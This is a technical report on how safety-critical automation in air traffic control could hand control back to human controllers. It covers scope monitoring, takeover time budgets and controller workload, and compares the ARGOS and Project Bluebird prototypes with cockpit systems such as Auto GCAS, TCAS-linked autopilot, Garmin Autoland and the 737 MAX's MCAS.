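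Four more aircraft are following on the same route, 40 miles apart, and will reach the storm at five-minute intervals. If the system handed each one to the controller separately, the controller would soon have five aircraft weaving around the storm while the software silently moved other aircraft nearby. The limit of two exits in 20 minutes is meant to prevent this. When the system predicts a third exit in that time, it requests supervision of the whole sector.

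### Warning margins and switching back

The ten-minute warning in this example is arbitrary. A real warning time would depend on how long a controller needs to take over and how far ahead the system can predict. An error of 10 knots in the forecast wind puts an aircraft about 1.7 miles from its predicted position after ten minutes, and 3.3 miles after twenty. Storms can also grow or fade in that time. A longer warning gives the controller more time but produces more requests to take over before exits that never happen. Controllers who receive many of these requests may stop taking them seriously.

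The software in de Rooij's experiment predicted conflicts up to eight minutes ahead by assuming that each aircraft would keep its current direction, speed and rate of climb. An aircraft due to turn at the next point on its route could enter a conflict that the software had not predicted. A scope monitor built in the same way would miss exits that follow a turn in the flight plan.

Some flights stay close to a limit for a long time. An aircraft flying alongside a storm might be 19 miles away at one weather update, 21 at the next and then 19 again. With a single limit of 20 miles, responsibility for the aircraft would switch between the automation and a human at every update. Separate limits for leaving the scope and returning to it prevent this. Engineers call the gap between the two limits hysteresis. A thermostat uses the same method to stop a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

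In the example, responsibility for the aircraft passes to the controller when it comes within 20 miles of the storm, and returns to the software only after the aircraft has been at least 30 miles away for five minutes. The controller therefore keeps some flights that the software could handle. By de Rooij's reasoning about doubtful flights, this is better than leaving the software with flights it can't handle. The system should probably also wait for the controller's consent before taking a flight back, because the controller may have plans for it that aren't in the software.

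### When nobody listed the condition

This monitoring works only for conditions on the list. The missing letter of agreement in de Rooij's experiment is a small example of an unlisted condition. The software handled the Amsterdam arrivals as its designers intended, and its rules did not mark the late descents as wrong. The controllers were watching the traffic, and six of the fourteen avoided the problem before any alert sounded, but by the Master Plan's chart, nobody would have been watching at level 4.

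A harder case is false data that looks normal. Suppose the sector relies on positions that aircraft calculate from satellite signals and broadcast. Someone on the ground transmits false satellite signals, and one aircraft begins to report a position 4 miles from where it is. The system shows the aircraft 6 miles from its neighbour, but the true distance is 2 miles. The updates arrive on time, the pilots answer promptly, and the weather is clear. Every condition in the table appears to hold, so the system keeps acting silently and makes no request.

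Developers of learned systems try to handle unlisted conditions by detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is often called out-of-distribution detection. One method measures how far a new input lies from the training data. Another runs several separately trained models on the same input and treats disagreement between them as a warning. The system can then signal that supervision is needed, even if no one listed the exact condition in advance.

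Such detectors can fail badly. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind tested models that estimate how likely an input is, given their training data. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated photographs of house numbers as more likely than new photographs of animals and vehicles. This shows that a detector can rate an input as typical even when it is obviously strange to a person. The result comes from image recognition, where much of the research on these detectors has been done, so it does not give an error rate for air traffic data.

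Even a detector that works well may raise too many false alarms, because unfamiliar situations are rare. If one flight in 1,000 is unfamiliar, 100,000 flights would include 100 unfamiliar ones. A detector that catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary flights would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 54 would be correct. The provider could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more unfamiliar flights.

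The detector might not help with the false position either. Aircraft fly through that position every night, so the input is wrong but familiar. Comparing it with radar would reveal the error, as long as radar covers the area and someone has required the comparison. The system could also compare each aircraft's reported movement with its predicted path. This would probably catch a sudden jump of 4 miles, but a slow drift could be mistaken for an error in the wind forecast.

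The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, part of the Master Plan, provides for tracking how systems perform over the short and long term and watching for early signs of degradation. This tracking could reveal a gradual decline, such as climb predictions that get worse as airlines bring in new aircraft. It is less likely to help with a fault that appears and becomes dangerous within minutes.

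The short-term conflict alert would not help in this case because it would use the same false position. An airliner's collision avoidance equipment measures the distance to other aircraft by exchanging signals with them directly, so the false position should not affect it. But it normally warns the pilots less than a minute before the two aircraft are closest.

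## How control returns to the human

Collision avoidance equipment is for when everything else has failed. A controller should have taken over long before that, but the Master Plan covers the handover in only a few sentences. To build the handover, engineers would have to define the possible states by who decides and who watches, and specify which events lead from one state to another.

### States and transitions

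| From | Event | To | Covered in the plan's definitions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | The system predicts that it will leave its scope | Request open | Yes, as a request or a suggestion |
| Request open | A controller responds | Level 3 or lower | Yes |
| Request open | Nobody responds | Unclear | No |
| Level 4 | A controller intervenes | Level 3 | Yes |
| Level 4 or 3 | The software fails outright | Level 0, or whatever the surviving tools support | No |
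| Level 3 or lower | Conditions suit level 4 again | Level 4 | No |

This report uses "request open" for a state the plan does not name, in which the system has requested supervision but nobody has started supervising. The software is still sending clearances that no one checks. If the request came ten minutes before the aircraft reach the edge of the scope, this is harmless until they get there, because the software can still handle that kind of traffic.

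A level 4 system may fail outright without issuing a request for the controller to take over. On the screen, a crashed system looks the same as one with nothing to do, since in both cases no messages appear and the aircraft fly on. A separate monitor therefore has to check that the software is running and sound an alarm when it stops. The controller cannot then fall back on level 3, which needs the same software to find solutions, and has to separate every aircraft by hand.

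The SESAR Joint Undertaking does not define an intervention. Turning an aircraft that the software controls clearly counts as one. It is less clear whether a controller intervenes by asking why the system turned an aircraft, or by telling it that a block of military airspace will close at 02:00. Entering the closure changes where the software sends aircraft, even though the controller has not chosen any clearance. If every input counted, controllers could not give the system information without ending level 4, but if only clearances counted, they could steer traffic indirectly while nobody supervised the result. Counting only clearances seems more workable, provided that the system checks new information against its scope before acting on it.

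The return to level 4 is also undefined. The controller on duty is the natural person to approve it, since at level 3 the controller already decides which aircraft the automation handles. The evidence the controller should need is harder to settle. If a thunderstorm ended silent action, the storm's departure is good evidence that silent action can resume. But a controller may also have stepped in because the software was about to climb one aircraft into the path of another. In that case every condition of the scope was met throughout, so a system that checked only those conditions would offer to resume at once, with the fault still in place. After such a correction, or after a software crash, someone should find out what went wrong before level 4 resumes. An engineer should probably do this the next day, rather than the controller during the shift.

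The controller's condition matters too. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) examined whether workload, fatigue and trust in automation can predict how well people take over when automation fails in simulated air traffic control. They suggest that a system could use such predictions to switch automation on or off before performance drops. At level 4, a prediction of poor performance would be hard to act on, because a tired controller safeguards poorly, which is a reason not to resume silent action, but also supervises poorly. The best response may be to call in a colleague.

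### The time a takeover needs

A takeover prevents a loss of separation only if:

time to loss of separation > time to notice + understand + decide + transmit + respond + move clear

The controller does the first four steps. "Respond" is the pilot's delay before starting the manoeuvre, and "move clear" is the time the manoeuvre takes to make the aircraft safe. Car researchers call the time available the "time budget" and the time the driver uses the "takeover time". *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of that research, describes only qualitatively how the two relate to the outcome, and offers this as a preliminary basis for designing sufficient budgets.

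In aviation, the time a controller has to take over depends on the aircraft's positions and speeds. If two aircraft fly head-on at the same height, each at 450 knots, the distance between them shrinks by 15 nautical miles a minute. If the system asks the controller to take over when they are 65 miles apart, that distance can shrink by 60 miles before it reaches the 5-mile minimum, which gives the controller 4 minutes.

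The table uses illustrative times for each step. It also includes a second, identical pair of aircraft elsewhere in the sector, which the system returns to the controller at the same moment as the first. The controller starts on the second pair after sending the clearance for the first.

| Step | Seconds | First pair: total seconds | First pair: miles apart | Second pair: total seconds | Second pair: miles apart |
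|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 | 10 | 62.5 | 120 | 35 |
| Understand | 60 | 70 | 47.5 | 180 | 20 |
| Decide | 20 | 90 | 42.5 | 200 | 15 |
| Transmit | 20 | 110 | 37.5 | 220 | 10 |
| Respond | 30 | 140 | 30 | 250 | 2.5 |
| Move clear | 60 | 200 | 15 | 310 | Already past each other |

The first takeover succeeds with 40 seconds to spare. The second needs 310 seconds and fails, because the aircraft lose separation after 240 seconds, before the pilot has begun the manoeuvre. The system would have to make its request at 82.5 miles or more to keep the second pair separated.

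The last step allows one minute for a descent of 1,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute. Avoiding the conflict with a turn requires about as much time. If one aircraft turns by 30 degrees and the other flies straight on, they will pass 5 miles apart only if the turn happens while they are at least 19.3 miles apart. Two aircraft flying head-on reach that distance 57 seconds before they would lose separation, and the turn itself takes additional time.

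Measurements can replace some of the other guesses. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, timed people supervising simulated drones. They took 81.5 seconds on average from selecting a drone with a problem to sending it a solution. The table allows 100 seconds for roughly the same steps of understanding, deciding and transmitting. The first takeover would need about 182 seconds with the measured average, but 239 of the 240 seconds available if the interaction were one standard deviation (57.6 seconds) slower. The participants were students and military personnel, and none had operated real drones, so their times are a better guide to how much responses vary than to how fast a controller would be.

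The time needed to notice a request depends on where the safeguarder is. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) cites estimates of around 20 seconds or more for a safe takeover, but these assume the person is already in the control room. A safeguarder who has gone to make coffee could use up the 40 spare seconds walking back.

For the later steps, *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* (Krauth et al., 2026) divides the overall reaction time into the controller's reaction, the pilot's response and the completion of the manoeuvre. It measures completion from the controller's instruction, so that figure already includes the pilot's response, and adding the two would count the delay twice. *Analysis and Prediction of Pilot Response Time to Air Traffic Control Clearances* used machine learning to forecast the delay before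 pilots began a manoeuvre, and found it difficult to do so accurately. If a pilot took the full 60 seconds that the night-time scope allows for a data link reply, the first takeover would need 230 seconds.

Small delays at each step of a takeover add up, and the time budget has to cover the total. A provider should therefore base the budget on slow takeovers rather than average ones.

### Several aircraft at once

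Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, during which a robot works acceptably without attention, and on the interaction effort, which is roughly the time a person spends on the robot before leaving it alone again:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

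If an aircraft needs 100 seconds of a controller's attention and can then fly for 600 seconds before it needs more, the fan-out is 7. The controller deals with one aircraft while the other six fly on.

This assumes that every aircraft gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell correct the formula by adding the time a machine spends waiting for the human:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

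With an average wait of 50 seconds, the fan-out in the example falls from 7 to 5. With 200 seconds, it falls to 3.

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. In the drone experiment, 12 people each supervised four drones that were attacking targets on a schedule. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. The second figure is longer than the total time available in the head-on example. A clear request for help should shorten the second kind of wait, but only if the system has detected that it needs help.

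Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity under heavy workload by 36% to 67%, depending on the type of software support. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Users of another version, which highlighted busy periods in the schedule and recommended changes, spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Each version had only three users, so the comparison is weak. Still, this result is a reason to be careful about filling the screen with suggestions during a handover.

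Aircraft in a sector are also less independent than the drones in the model, since resolving one conflict may create another. Olsen and Goodrich note that robots get in each other's way in a crowded space and that interaction effort rises as one person controls more of them. A fan-out calculated from the time needed for one aircraft is therefore probably too high for a busy sector.

More importantly, fan-out describes a steady flow of problems, while a change of level can return many aircraft at once. In the head-on example, the controller spends 110 seconds on each conflict, and the pilot and aircraft need another 90. If several such conflicts arrive together with the same deadline, the *n*th is resolved after 110*n* + 90 seconds. Four minutes is enough for one conflict, and ten minutes is enough for four. Seven would take 14 minutes and 20 seconds, even though the controller's fan-out is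 7. If a second controller took one of the two pairs, both takeovers could succeed in 200 seconds.

A provider can use this calculation to check a scope against the events that might end it. In the night-time example, aircraft reach the storm five minutes apart, so the controller can finish with each one before the next arrives. A failure of the data link on the ground is much worse because it could return all twelve aircraft to the controller at once, and the system could hardly predict it ten minutes ahead. Few of the twelve would be in conflict at that moment, but the controller would have to check all of them to find out which.

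### Should every intervention end level 4?

Under the Master Plan, any human intervention returns the system to level 3. This rule has the advantage of clarity. The controller knows that supervision begins with the intervention, and an investigator can later find the exact time in the log. If the whole sector reverts, nobody has to remember which aircraft need watching.

But controllers may then put off a small correction to avoid supervising the whole sector. In the head-on example, 45 seconds of hesitation would be enough to make the first takeover fail. That controllers would hesitate is an inference from the extra work intervening creates, not an experimental result.

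The evidence is better on how often controllers want to step in. The Maastricht controllers in the 2024 Delft study repeatedly took over a flight, gave it a shortcut and handed it back. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) describes a NASA simulation in which five air traffic managers with current controller ratings handled about twice today's traffic in high-altitude sectors near Cleveland. Software detected the conflicts and could send solutions to the aircraft by itself if the changes were small enough. Over six 40-minute runs, the aircraft received 709 changes of route, height or speed, and the software sent 288 of them without involving a controller.

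The other 421 come to about 14 per controller in each run, or one every three minutes. If each had put the whole sector under supervision for even two minutes, the sectors would have spent up to 70% of the time at level 3. This estimate overstates what would happen at level 4, because the NASA controllers had orders to monitor the automation and the software deferred some conflicts to them. But it suggests that level 4 would not last long in a sector where controllers took part at a similar rate.

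Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, and discouraging them might do no harm, but a rule that did so would also deter useful ones. The most active of the five controllers often acted before the software did, partly because he did not trust its solutions. The most passive left far more to the software, and neither had a loss of separation that the researchers attributed to the controller or the automation. Their sectors differed in size and traffic, though, so the comparison does not show that the active controller could have safely done less.

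### Reverting less than the whole sector

The NASA controllers could take back control of individual aircraft. By typing "NU" (no uplinks) and selecting an aircraft, a controller stopped the software from sending that aircraft solutions to conflicts without the controller's involvement. Typing "AU" (allow uplinks) restored the automation. The label on the screen showed which aircraft were set to "NU".

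Controllers used the first command 100 times, and in 87% of cases they blocked both aircraft in a conflict, so that it did not become a mixed conflict. When they restored the automation themselves, they did so after an average of 115 seconds (range 20 to 379).

In the system Cabrall and colleagues describe, automation also resumed when the aircraft passed to the next controller. This saves the new controller from inheriting a restriction without knowing the reason for it, but it restores automatic action without anyone checking that the reason no longer applies.

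| What reverts after a change to one flight | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sector | Everyone knows who is watching | Small changes are costly |
| That flight only | Small changes are cheap | The software may move a neighbour into its path |
| That flight and those likely to conflict with it | The controller handles both sides of each conflict | The prediction may miss a flight, or the group may grow |
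| Nothing, because the software checks and sends the change | Level 4 continues | The controller may not know whether the software considered the reason for the change |

The last design treats the controller's change as a request to the automation. Reitsma (2025), in *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, proposes a similar design for cockpits with fewer pilots, in which a pilot starts a sequence of actions on the aircraft's systems and the automation completes it alone. A controller could request a shortcut in the same way, and the system would accept it if the new route stayed within the scope.

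A provider can use different designs for different cases. If the controller steps in to give a flight a shortcut, that is not evidence of a software fault, so at most the flight and its neighbours need to revert. If the controller steps in because the software has made a mistake, the same fault could affect any aircraft in the sector, so all of them should go to level 3 or lower. The controller could give the reason by pressing one of two buttons. Because a person in a hurry may press the wrong one, sector-wide reversion should be the default.

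### Buying time

An earlier alert from the system can make it easier for a human to take over. NASA researchers Verma, Ballinger and colleagues describe a conflict alert for the airspace around airports that uses aircraft's intended paths, whereas the existing alert mainly assumes that they will continue as they are. In earlier experiments, the new tool gave controllers more time before a loss of separation and produced fewer false alerts. Consiglio and Wilson, who studied cockpit-based automated separation, note that frequent false alerts can reduce pilots' trust and affect how quickly they respond.

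The system can also take a safe holding action before it hands over. Slowing the aircraft gains little time. If both aircraft in the head-on example reduced speed by 10%, the controller would gain 27 seconds, but the second pair needs 70 seconds. Stopping a climb or moving an aircraft to a free level gains much more time because the aircraft can then stay apart for many minutes. Meanwhile, the system can stop accepting new traffic so that the controller's task does not grow.

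A holding action has to be simpler than the problem that triggered the request for help, or the software may fail at that too. If the software crashes, it can't send a holding action at all. To prepare for that, designers could require every silent clearance to leave the aircraft free of conflicts for the next ten minutes, even if no further clearance follows, which would give the controller that long to take over. The requirement would rule out some efficient solutions, such as a climb towards another aircraft that depends on a second clearance to stop it in time.

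In the NASA simulation, a separate backstop program could turn an aircraft without waiting for the controller if a conflict remained two minutes before the predicted loss of separation. It sent about 36 of the 288 fully automatic changes. Several controllers disliked its solutions because it could only turn aircraft, when stopping a climb would often have been easier. They could use the "NU" command to block the program from turning an aircraft, but that aircraft then lost the backstop's protection.

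Such a program would save the second pair in the head-on example. It would act after 120 seconds, the pilot would take 30 seconds to respond, and the aircraft would need 60 to move clear, so the pair would be safe after about 210 seconds. But in the table, the controller also notices the request for that pair at 120 seconds. The screen would have to show at once that the software had already turned one of the aircraft. Otherwise the controller might spend the next 100 seconds working out a clearance that turns it back.

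## Systems that already act within a fixed scope

In the NASA simulation, the backstop turned aircraft without waiting for a controller. A few cockpit systems do something similar in real aircraft, usually for less than a minute at a time. In air traffic control, the nearest equivalents are still prototypes. Four questions help compare these systems with levels 3 and 4: what the system's scope is, how silently it acts, what happens when a person intervenes, and what is left for that person to do.

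### ARGOS at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the Maastricht centre, is developing a system there called ARGOS to take over control of simple flights. Maastricht's current tools only detect conflicts. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the new system will also show the controller the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, "under certain conditions (e.g. night traffic)", carry them out on its own. The controller would still choose the solution except when ARGOS acts on its own.

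In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx describes two paths to that last stage. On Path A, designers automate more and more functions for all traffic at once, which leads through a stage where software makes the decisions and operators monitor it. On Path B, they introduce full automation early in a constrained environment and then widen that environment, skipping the monitoring stage. Hendrickx, who heads the centre's development of air traffic management, says Maastricht chose Path B. In the Master Plan's terms, the centre intends to bypass level 3 for simple flights.

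At the end of either path, the system supervises itself with the help of "a few system engineers". The engineers could notice a stopped computer or a lost data feed, but they would not normally judge a clearance. This resembles the compromise reading of level 4, in which the safeguarder watches the system's condition instead of its decisions. Controllers would still work nearby, handling the complex flights. Hendrickx does not describe what happens if a controller steps in on a flight that ARGOS controls.

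He is more specific about how the software should separate aircraft. The required distance between them increases with how far ahead their paths are predicted, from 5 nautical miles now to 6 in one minute and 8 in eight minutes. The two aircraft in the earlier crossing example are closest after five and a quarter minutes, so if the requirement rises evenly between one and eight minutes, the software would have to plan for them to pass about 7.2 miles apart. The extra distance allows for errors in the predicted paths. At eight minutes, the extra 3 miles would cover an error of about 22 knots in the speed at which two aircraft approach each other.

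ARGOS also checks on the ground whether pilots have entered its clearances correctly. After it sends a new altitude over the data link, it reads the altitude selected in the cockpit, which the aircraft transmits. After it sends a new route, it reads the path the aircraft's computer is set to fly. If a pilot cleared to 33,000 feet enters 35,000, the software can detect the mistake before the aircraft climbs past its cleared level, without a controller having to notice.

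Two items on Hendrickx's list of "advanced" requirements matter a great deal for the scope: sorting flights into basic and non-basic, and converting letters of agreement into digital form. A missing rule from such a letter was the main cause of the conflict alerts in de Rooij's 2025 experiment. The order of the list suggests that ARGOS was meant to solve conflicts before it could tell which flights it should handle.

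According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, by January 2026 ARGOS had come closer than any other system to automating controllers' decisions, but it was not yet in operation. Path B is therefore still a plan.

### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's digital twin, a simulation of British en-route airspace built from recorded radar, weather and clearance data. AI agents can practise controlling traffic in the simulation.

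The partners tested two of these agents with exercises that NATS uses to examine trainees on its basic course. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts and from training material. Falcon searches for the combination of paths that gets every aircraft through the sector safely and efficiently. Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises in a fictional sector, and sent its instructions directly to the simulator without anyone approving them. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report, from which a separate assessor decided whether the agent was good enough in each of four areas:

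| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In their comments, the assessors recorded no loss of separation by either agent. Both agents failed on safety because they did not meet the standard NATS teaches trainees, which is to issue clearances that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six cases in which it failed to ensure separation by this standard. Level 4 software would have to meet much the same standard for its clearances to stay safe if the software crashed.

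*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, an agent design that tests its plans by simulating 15 minutes of traffic in which the aircraft receive no further instructions.

The exam was easier than the job because the researchers left out radio communication and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. The grading seems fairly dependable. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, and they agreed about as well on the agents' runs as on the human trainees'.

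The next step is a shadow trial. Aerospace America reports that the partners planned an experiment for 2026 in which an agent receives live data on aircraft in flight. In January, Keane and colleagues still described the trial as an aim and said the connection to live data was under development. Data will flow only to the agent, so its clearances cannot reach a pilot, and the controllers on duty will handle the traffic as usual.

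A shadow trial is a safe way to test an agent's decisions, but as soon as the agent turns an aircraft that the real controller leaves alone, the simulated traffic no longer matches the real traffic. The trial also never requires anyone to take control back from the agent. Keane and colleagues place the agents between EASA's Levels 2 and 3 because they choose and carry out actions "within some spectrum of human override", but a shadow trial cannot show where on that spectrum they belong. NATS now uses the digital twin technology for a more modest purpose, to help select trainee controllers.

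The US Federal Aviation Administration is not giving its new traffic-management tool, SMART, any authority to act on its own. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) quotes Phillip Buckendorf, head of the company building it, as saying, "The machine never makes a decision." The agency unveiled the $875 million tool in September 2026 and will try it first at three airports in the Washington area.

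### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The clearest working example of silent action is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. It uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system runs in the background and acts only at the last instant. The pilot can override it but does not have to do anything.

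Engineers had tried warnings first. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Burns, whose team worked on Auto GCAS, as saying that six earlier warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. Many of the warnings also came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

A simplified calculation shows why warnings have to come early. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots loses about 420 feet every second and needs roughly 750 feet to level out at 5 g. If a pilot takes three seconds to react, the warning has to sound at about 2,000 feet. A fighter pilot may well dive below that height on purpose, and would then get an unnecessary warning. An automatic system doesn't have to act until about 750 feet, when few pilots would still be diving deliberately.

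*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why the designers put preventing nuisance warnings first, ahead of recovering the aircraft. Pilots may switch off a system that gives too many nuisance warnings, and it then cannot protect them. The designers could also tolerate some missed recoveries because the pilot is already flying the aircraft and remains the main protection against hitting the ground.

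Air Combat Command reports that tests of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System up to the autumn of 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By 2016, its software was on more than 600 F-16s. An undated count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. At least one of these pilots was unconscious and could not have responded to any warning (The Aviationist, *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot*, 2016).

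### Collision avoidance through the autopilot

The collision avoidance equipment on airliners, TCAS, tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Pilots traditionally had to disconnect the autopilot and follow this instruction, called a resolution advisory, by hand. Airbus cites an April 2021 EUROCONTROL study in which crews responded correctly in only 58.7% of cases. In 29.8%, they changed the aircraft's path but did not reach the target. In the remaining 11.5%, they did not react or reacted excessively, sometimes in the opposite direction.

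Airbus connected the autopilot to the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). FlightGlobal explains that if the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, it flies the manoeuvre. The aircraft starts to respond within three to five seconds and returns to its selected altitude once the advisory ends, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. SESAR JU's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* reports a delay of no more than four seconds in a 2011 trial. Airbus first certified the function on the A380, and Airframer reports that the company planned to offer it as a retrofit for its other fly-by-wire aircraft.

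The crew receives the advisory and monitors the autopilot's response, so this system is similar to level 3. But the monitoring begins with an alert and is soon over, so it requires little patience. Intervening is also simple. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, notes that the display guides a pilot who decides to fly the manoeuvre by hand. By contrast, a controller who takes over from level 4 has to work out the software's plan.

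### Garmin Autoland

Garmin introduced Autoland in 2019 for emergencies in which no one on board can fly. It takes over the aircraft, flies it to an airport and lands without human help. It was first used in service on 20 December 2025, on a flight whose pilots turned out to be fine.

A Beechcraft King Air had a pressurisation problem while flying from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither of the two pilots was incapacitated. *Flying* cites the chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that Autoland activated by itself after the cabin altitude (the height at which the outside air would be as thin as the air in the cabin) passed safe levels. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* adds that the failure happened at 23,000 feet and that the crew left the system in control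 as a "conservative judgment". The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

Leaving Autoland on made sense, because thin air can impair pilots' judgment before they notice. With it on, the pilots did not have to decide whether they were still fit to fly. Because Autoland can land the aircraft itself, they could also watch it without having to take over by a deadline.

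Autoland communicates more than the other systems because it sends automated messages about the emergency. In this case, the messages wrongly described the pilots as incapacitated. The system had detected a loss of cabin pressure, which suggests that the pilots are in trouble but does not prove it. The mistake seems to have done no harm, since controllers had to make way for the aircraft anyway. A similar mistake at level 4 could be worse. If the system wrongly reported that a controller had taken over, the system and the controller might each leave a conflict for the other to resolve.

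King Air Magazine reports that Blackhawk Aerospace, which had installed the system in February 2025, said the landing moved the technology from theoretical to proven. But one landing is too few to establish how reliable Autoland is, and two able pilots were there to help if it went wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted without the pilots' approval in a narrow range of conditions. The aircraft's larger engines would have made it unstable in rare situations. Albright (2019) writes that Boeing added MCAS to counter this without having to apply for a new type certificate or require more pilot training. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

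On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a false reading of this angle shortly after take-off from Jakarta. Maintenance staff had not detected that the sensor was miscalibrated. MCAS used data from that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down, although the aircraft's angle was normal. The crew fought it but did not understand what was happening. According to AirInsight (2019), the recording ends 11 minutes and 38 seconds after the aircraft left the ground. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346.

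*The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation*, a UK government article from August 2019, concluded that a human in the cockpit "cannot always override the automated system". That is right about the outcome of the Lion Air flight, but the pilots could have overridden the system by switching off the motor that moves the stabiliser. Boeing's safety case depended on pilots recognising the problem and doing this, yet the Lion Air pilots lacked almost everything they needed to do so.

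The pilots had no way of knowing that MCAS existed. Indonesian investigators quoted by PBS found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned it. A nose that keeps dropping is much harder to diagnose if the pilots have never heard of the system responsible. A warning light for the faulty sensor was optional, and this aircraft did not have one. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that other alerts overwhelmed the crew, and also lists lapses in training and in how the pilots worked together.

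Boeing also followed Federal Aviation Administration guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The head-on example in air traffic control, by comparison, allowed the controller 10 seconds to notice a request and another 60 to understand the situation.

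Even when the pilots countered MCAS, the system could activate again and undo their correction. The investigators concluded that, with these repeated activations, Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response proved incorrect. Under the Master Plan's rule for level 4, the first human intervention would have ended automatic action until someone restored it. MCAS had no such rule, so the pilots had to keep correcting it as long as the false reading continued.

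Finally, MCAS could not detect that it was acting outside its intended conditions, because the false angle reading that triggered it was also its only evidence that it should act. The earlier example of false satellite positions showed the same weakness, since every condition of the scope appeared to be met.

An older accident shows that an intervention can also change too much without anyone noticing. According to the UK government article, the captain of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 let his children sit on the flight deck in 1994. One of them pushed against the control column for 30 seconds, which switched the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, to manual control while the autopilot kept control of everything else. A silent warning light came on, but the pilots, who were used to audible warnings, apparently missed it. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a mountain range, killing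 everyone on board. A level 4 system may act silently, but any change in who is in control needs to be impossible for the pilots to miss.

### Why continuous traffic control is harder

| System | When it acts | Does the crew get an alert? | If a pilot intervenes | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Just before the aircraft would hit the ground | Not needed | The pilot overrides it | Nothing |
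| TCAS with autopilot | During a resolution advisory | Yes | The pilot flies the same manoeuvre by hand | Monitor the manoeuvre |
| Garmin Autoland | In an emergency, until landing | Yes | The pilot takes control back | Nothing |
| MCAS, as on Lion Air 610 | When one sensor shows too large an angle | No | It may act again | Recognise the fault and switch off the motor within seconds |

Like the systems that worked, MCAS had a narrow scope and a simple trigger. But it relied on a single sensor, and its task had no natural end while that sensor's false reading lasted. Auto GCAS combines several sources of data, and TCAS measures the distance to the other aircraft directly, without relying on the radar picture or anyone's judgment. Both stop once the danger has passed, and Autoland's task ends on the runway.

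Controlling traffic has no natural end. Aircraft keep entering the sector, so if the software stops, the controller suddenly has to separate all of them, whereas a pilot simply keeps flying when Auto GCAS stops. The software also has no single event to wait for. With twelve aircraft, it has to watch 66 pairs for conflicts and check that solving one does not create another. An independent radar would help by revealing a false position, but it would not show that an otherwise sensible clearance breaks a local rule.

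The two kinds of system also have to make opposite trade-offs in doubtful cases. Auto GCAS can hold off because a pilot is already flying the aircraft. Level 4 separation software has to act because it is primarily responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and any conflict it misses is left to the safety nets.

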